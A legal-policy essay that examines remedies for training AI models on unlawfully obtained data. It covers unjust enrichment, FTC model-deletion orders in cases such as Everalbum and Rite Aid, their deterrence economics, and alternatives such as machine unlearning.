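*Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2025) proposes a more modest payment. Unjust enrichment is a body of law that can make people pay for benefits they have no right to keep for free, even if they did nothing wrong. If a doctor treats an unconscious man in the street, the man owes the doctor the market price of the treatment, not the value of his life. Under the proposal, AI developers would pay creators roughly the market value of what the creators contributed to training. Creators would not receive the developers' profits and could not stop the training.

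Some scholars propose unjust enrichment as a remedy because they think copyright law offers only two outcomes, both bad. If training infringes copyright, injunctions and damages could end the development of generative AI. If it is fair use, creators get nothing and have less reason to produce the work that future models need. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, propose the same remedy for a different reason. They argue that it captures what is wrongful about using data without permission, which intellectual property and privacy law do not.

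Claims to someone's gain are useful when harm is hard to prove, because they do not always require a financial loss, as the Supreme Court held for the SEC in *Sripetch*. They may also help when harm is hard to trace. Gordon-Tapiero points out in an article on deepfakes that victims could sue the company that developed the technology without identifying the person who used it.

A market-price payment does little to deter, because a developer that might never have to pay it has no financial reason to ask permission first. This matters less for Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, who want creators to be paid while training continues.

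US courts may not accept the claim. *Digital Fools Gold*, an article from the law firm Haynes Boone, reports that courts have rejected attempts to stop the scraping of public data using unjust enrichment and other theories outside copyright. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, by contrast, ask only for payment. A larger obstacle may be preemption, the rule that federal copyright law can displace overlapping state claims. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan answer that training is separate from the copying that creates a dataset. But a developer normally has to copy a book to train on it, so a court might well treat the two as one act.

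The law also denies payment to people who confer a benefit without insisting on being paid. A homeowner who installs security cameras cannot charge the neighbors, even though the cameras protect them too. If a developer used a professional novelist's books, the novelist is more like the doctor than the homeowner. Someone who posted holiday photographs for anyone to see has a weaker claim. The ten million people in the consent example did not give their records away, but they never offered them for sale, so a court would have no customary price to award them.

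## What FTC orders to delete AI models take from a company

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can order a company to destroy wrongly obtained data and every model built with it. The FTC calls this kind of model deletion order algorithmic disgorgement. It avoids the problem of measuring gain, because the FTC does not have to work out what the data or models were worth.

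As an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued for the remedy on the grounds that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithms it develops with them. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), an article from the law firm Mintz, also says she based the remedy on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law."

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. It alleged that the firm had misrepresented how it would use information gathered through a Facebook app, and Digiday reports that the final order covered algorithms as well as data. Cambridge Analytica had shut down the year before, so it can't have lost much from the order.

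### Everalbum's face recognition models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Everalbum Complaint*, the company took millions of faces from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019. It combined them with public images to make four datasets for developing face recognition.

Face recognition in Ever was on by default for most users until April 2019, and they could not turn it off, though a help page implied that it was applied only for users who had turned it on. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum told people it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, then kept the photos until at least October 2019. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since the start of 2017.

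The settlement became final in May 2021 and required no payment from Everalbum. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum had to confirm the deletions under penalty of perjury.

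The order covered models built from the photos of people who had chosen to use face recognition, as well as people who had no choice. Everalbum tested and then discarded what it developed from the first two datasets, and sent the technology from the third to a government laboratory for accuracy tests. The complaint links only the fourth dataset to a product sold to other businesses, and that dataset used only photos from users who had switched face recognition on. Their consent was limited, because the pop-up message asked whether Ever should use face recognition to create albums and did not mention training a commercial product. A court measuring Everalbum's gain would have had to decide whether revenue from that product counted, but the FTC could order deletion without deciding this.

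*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) welcomed the settlement because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception." But the settlement may have taken little from the company. Everalbum had closed its photo app, Ever, in 2020, citing competition from Apple and Google (Weil, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021), and kept its face recognition business, Paravision. According to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse*, the company responded to the settlement by saying that its latest model used no data from Ever.

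In a compliance report from about May 2022, Paravision told the FTC that it had trained the technology it sold on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. It also said that its technology ranked among the best in the world. If the company's statements are accurate, the order destroyed models that Paravision had already replaced. The company kept its business and whatever its engineers had learned from building the old models.

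### Deletion with a fine

The next case, against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, involved a payment. The companies offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they collected children's names, birth dates, weights and food records without proper parental consent. Hundreds of users who signed up as over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, but could keep using the app. The companies also kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

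The 2022 settlement required the companies to pay $1.5 million and delete the children's data unless parents had since agreed to let them keep it. They also had to destroy any "affected work product". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), this would include models and algorithms developed with the data. But the FTC did not allege that the companies had trained any models on it. If they had not, this part of the order cost them nothing, and the fine was the main financial sanction.

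The FTC could fine WW but not Everalbum because WW and Kurbo had allegedly broken a specific children's privacy rule that carries civil penalties, while Everalbum had allegedly broken only the general ban on deception. Chopra explained that the Commission had never turned its many settlements over deceptive data practices into a formal rule, so it could not seek penalties the first time it caught a company.

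In April 2021 the FTC lost another way to take money from companies. It had long used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask courts for injunctions, to make companies give up their profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held that the section does not authorize such payments. In a 2025 review in the online journal Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement for the tools the agency was losing. This could explain why the FTC ordered deletion more often after 2021, but not why it started, since the Cambridge Analytica order came more than a year before the ruling.

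Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* argues that deletion survives *AMG* because it is not really disgorgement. A deletion order governs a company's future conduct and does not make it hand over past profits, so a court can treat the order as an ordinary injunction. Letting the company keep those profits probably keeps the remedy legal, but it also weakens deterrence.

A fine does not always remove the profit either. In 2019 the FTC settled with Google and YouTube over illegally obtained children's data, and let them keep the algorithms that the data had improved. According to Chopra's analysis, the companies still profited after paying a civil penalty.

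### What the company keeps

Suppose a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, and the model has already earned it $3 million that it could not have earned lawfully. If the FTC ordered the model deleted, buying lawful data and training a replacement would cost $1 million. If the chance of such an order is 25 percent, its expected cost is $250,000, and the company expects to end up $2.75 million ahead. Even if the order were certain, the company would keep $2 million.

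Taking the $3 million gain would be a stronger threat, with an expected liability of $750,000. To offset the company's chance of escaping liability, a court could divide the gain by the 25 percent chance of liability and order a payment of $12 million. Deletion can't be increased in this way, because a model can be deleted only once. The FTC can order deletion without estimating the gain. But if the order takes less than the gain, the wrong remains profitable however much harm it does, just as it does when a court underestimates the gain in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

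Deletion seems more threatening when the company cannot replace the model, but the company can still expect to profit from breaking the law. Suppose there is no lawful substitute for the data, and the model would earn another $20 million if the company kept it. A deletion order would cost the company that $20 million, or $5 million on average if the chance of an order is 25 percent. If the company had obeyed the law, it would never have had the model. By using the data, it gets the first $3 million for certain and has a 75 percent chance of the other $20 million, so it expects to make $18 million. The order leaves the company worse off than obeying the law only if the order comes before the model has earned back its development cost.

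Now suppose that nearly all of the model's value comes from lawful data. Without the unlawful data, the model would still earn $20 million from now on, but the company used that data and made an extra $3 million. If it cannot afford to train the model again, a deletion order would destroy the $20 million that it would have earned anyway. The threat of an order would deter the company because the expected loss of this lawful value, $5 million, exceeds the $3 million gain.

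The size of the sanction therefore depends mainly on how hard the model is to replace, which is not necessarily related to how much the company gained or how many people it harmed.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a remedy for unlawful training has to apply to the model itself. A developer that only has to delete the source files when caught keeps what the model learned from them, and taking data without permission can be cheaper than licensing it. They also draw on trade secret law, where a US appeals court recognized in 1990 that an injunction can cancel the head start a company gained by misusing secrets. Unlawful data can likewise help a developer reach the market sooner.

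The argument is convincing against orders that cover only the files. But deleting the model doesn't cancel the head start either if the developer has already won customers and can quickly train a replacement. A ban on selling similar products for as long as the head start lasted would come closer to cancelling it. Everalbum's order contained no such ban, and Paravision stayed in the market.

### When the order destroys too much

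Wilf-Townsend mainly objects to deletion that is out of proportion to the wrong. According to the Jotwell review, the FTC has followed a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company loses the whole model if it obtained any of the training data illegally. The rule applies regardless of where the model's value comes from or what society loses when the model is deleted.

The disproportion could be enormous for a large language model. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and one ten-thousandth of the training data is unlawful. If all the data were equally valuable, the unlawful part would account for $100,000 of that spending, and deletion would destroy ten thousand times as much. But Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that a model's performance depends heavily on a small amount of high-quality text, such as professional journalism. A newspaper's archive could therefore contribute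 much more than its share of the data, but it would have to contribute thousands of times more to justify deletion as a gain-based sanction.

Wilf-Townsend argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024) that deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. Copyright law clearly authorizes courts to order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies, but Kaminski found in 2025 that deletion had barely come up in litigation.

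The FTC's orders from 2019 to 2024 did not target general-purpose models of this kind. Besides the cases already described, the FTC issued orders over videos from Amazon's Ring cameras and pupils' data at an education technology company, and a 2024 order against the software company Avast. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* covers the Ring and education technology cases.

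Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If only a small part does, deletion might still be justified, depending on how culpable the company was, how the hardships compare and whether a narrower remedy would work. Kaminski objects that the first step would bring back the valuation problems that deletion was supposed to avoid. A rough answer might be enough in extreme cases, since a court doesn't need to price a few thousand photographs to tell that they did not create a billion-dollar language model. A rough answer would help much less with a model like Everalbum's, which combined users' photos with public datasets.

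Deletion can also be worthwhile because it prevents further harm, whatever the company earned. For example, destroying a model that keeps revealing people's medical records stops it from revealing more. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the second article in Kaminski's review, separates this use of deletion from the attempt to remove profits. Lee compares the preventive use to a product recall, which a regulator can order because a product is dangerous, even if its maker did nothing wrong.

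The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores to deter theft. The FTC (2023) alleged that it failed to keep out low-quality images, monitor false matches or train its employees adequately. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Groundbreaking Action Against Rite Aid for Unfair Use of AI* (2024) calls the case the agency's first action over allegedly biased and unfair use of AI. Rite Aid had to destroy the images and any models derived from them and, according to Mondaq's *The Crackdown Commences*, ensure that outside companies that had received the images did the same.

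A deletion order has no milder version, whereas recalls usually come in degrees, from warning labels and small repairs to refunds and a halt in production. Lee argues that this range lets regulators protect consumers without always taking away a useful product.

Lee's other objections concern who bears the loss. Several companies may contribute to an AI system, with one collecting the data, another training the model and others building products on it. Deleting the model may barely affect the company that did wrong, while businesses that had no part in the wrongdoing lose a tool they depend on. Lee accepts that deletion could still be right if the offense is egregious or the potential harm very large.

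The wrongdoer and the model can end up in different companies. On March 30, 2026, for example, the FTC accused the dating site OkCupid of breaking its own privacy policy by giving users' data to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* reports that location and demographic data went with the photos. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* reports that an OkCupid founder had invested in Clarifai. Some of the gain from the transfer might therefore have appeared in the value of that stake and not in OkCupid's accounts.

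Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the proposed settlement prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose data. The settlement does not require any deletion, and it includes no fine, according to Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing*. An order telling OkCupid to delete its own models would not have covered the models trained at Clarifai.

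Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, about twelve years after it received the photos in 2014. Face recognition has improved so much since then that the old models probably had little commercial value left.

### Removing only the data's influence

A narrower order would make the developer remove only what a model learned from the unlawful data. Researchers call the methods for doing this "machine unlearning." Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider unlearning, further training and filters on the model's output before ordering deletion. Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss similar alternatives in a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode.

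The most reliable way to remove data's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that data, which for a large model can cost a company nearly as much as deleting it. A developer can reduce this cost by planning ahead, for example by dividing the training data among several smaller models and combining their answers. Removing a record then requires retraining only the model that used it. Other methods adjust the finished model directly, which is cheaper, but it is harder to confirm that they have worked.

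The evidence so far does not justify relying on the cheaper methods. Utsunomiya and colleagues note that the influence of training data spreads through a model's parameters and that developers cannot always remove it cleanly. Output filters do even less because they leave the parameters unchanged, and people can sometimes still extract the hidden material.

Utsunomiya and colleagues recommend that developers save frequent copies of a model during training. If some of the data turns out to be unlawful, the developer can return to the last copy made before training on that data began and continue from there with lawful data. A developer that added the data nine-tenths of the way through training would have to repeat only the last tenth, while one that mixed it in from the beginning would have to start again.

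They also argue that even perfect unlearning would not cancel a developer's liability, because the unlawful copying has already happened. A court could accept this and still choose unlearning as the remedy, since liability and remedy are separate questions.

Unlearning would reduce the damage to lawful parts of a model and to businesses that use the model, but it would weaken deterrence. In the example of the $3 million gain, suppose the company could remove the data's influence for $50,000 instead of retraining for $1 million. With a 25 percent chance of an order, the expected cost would fall from $250,000 to $12,500. The regulator would need to add a payment to make the wrongdoing unprofitable, but the FTC had no power to seek a civil penalty in a first case of deception like Everalbum's.
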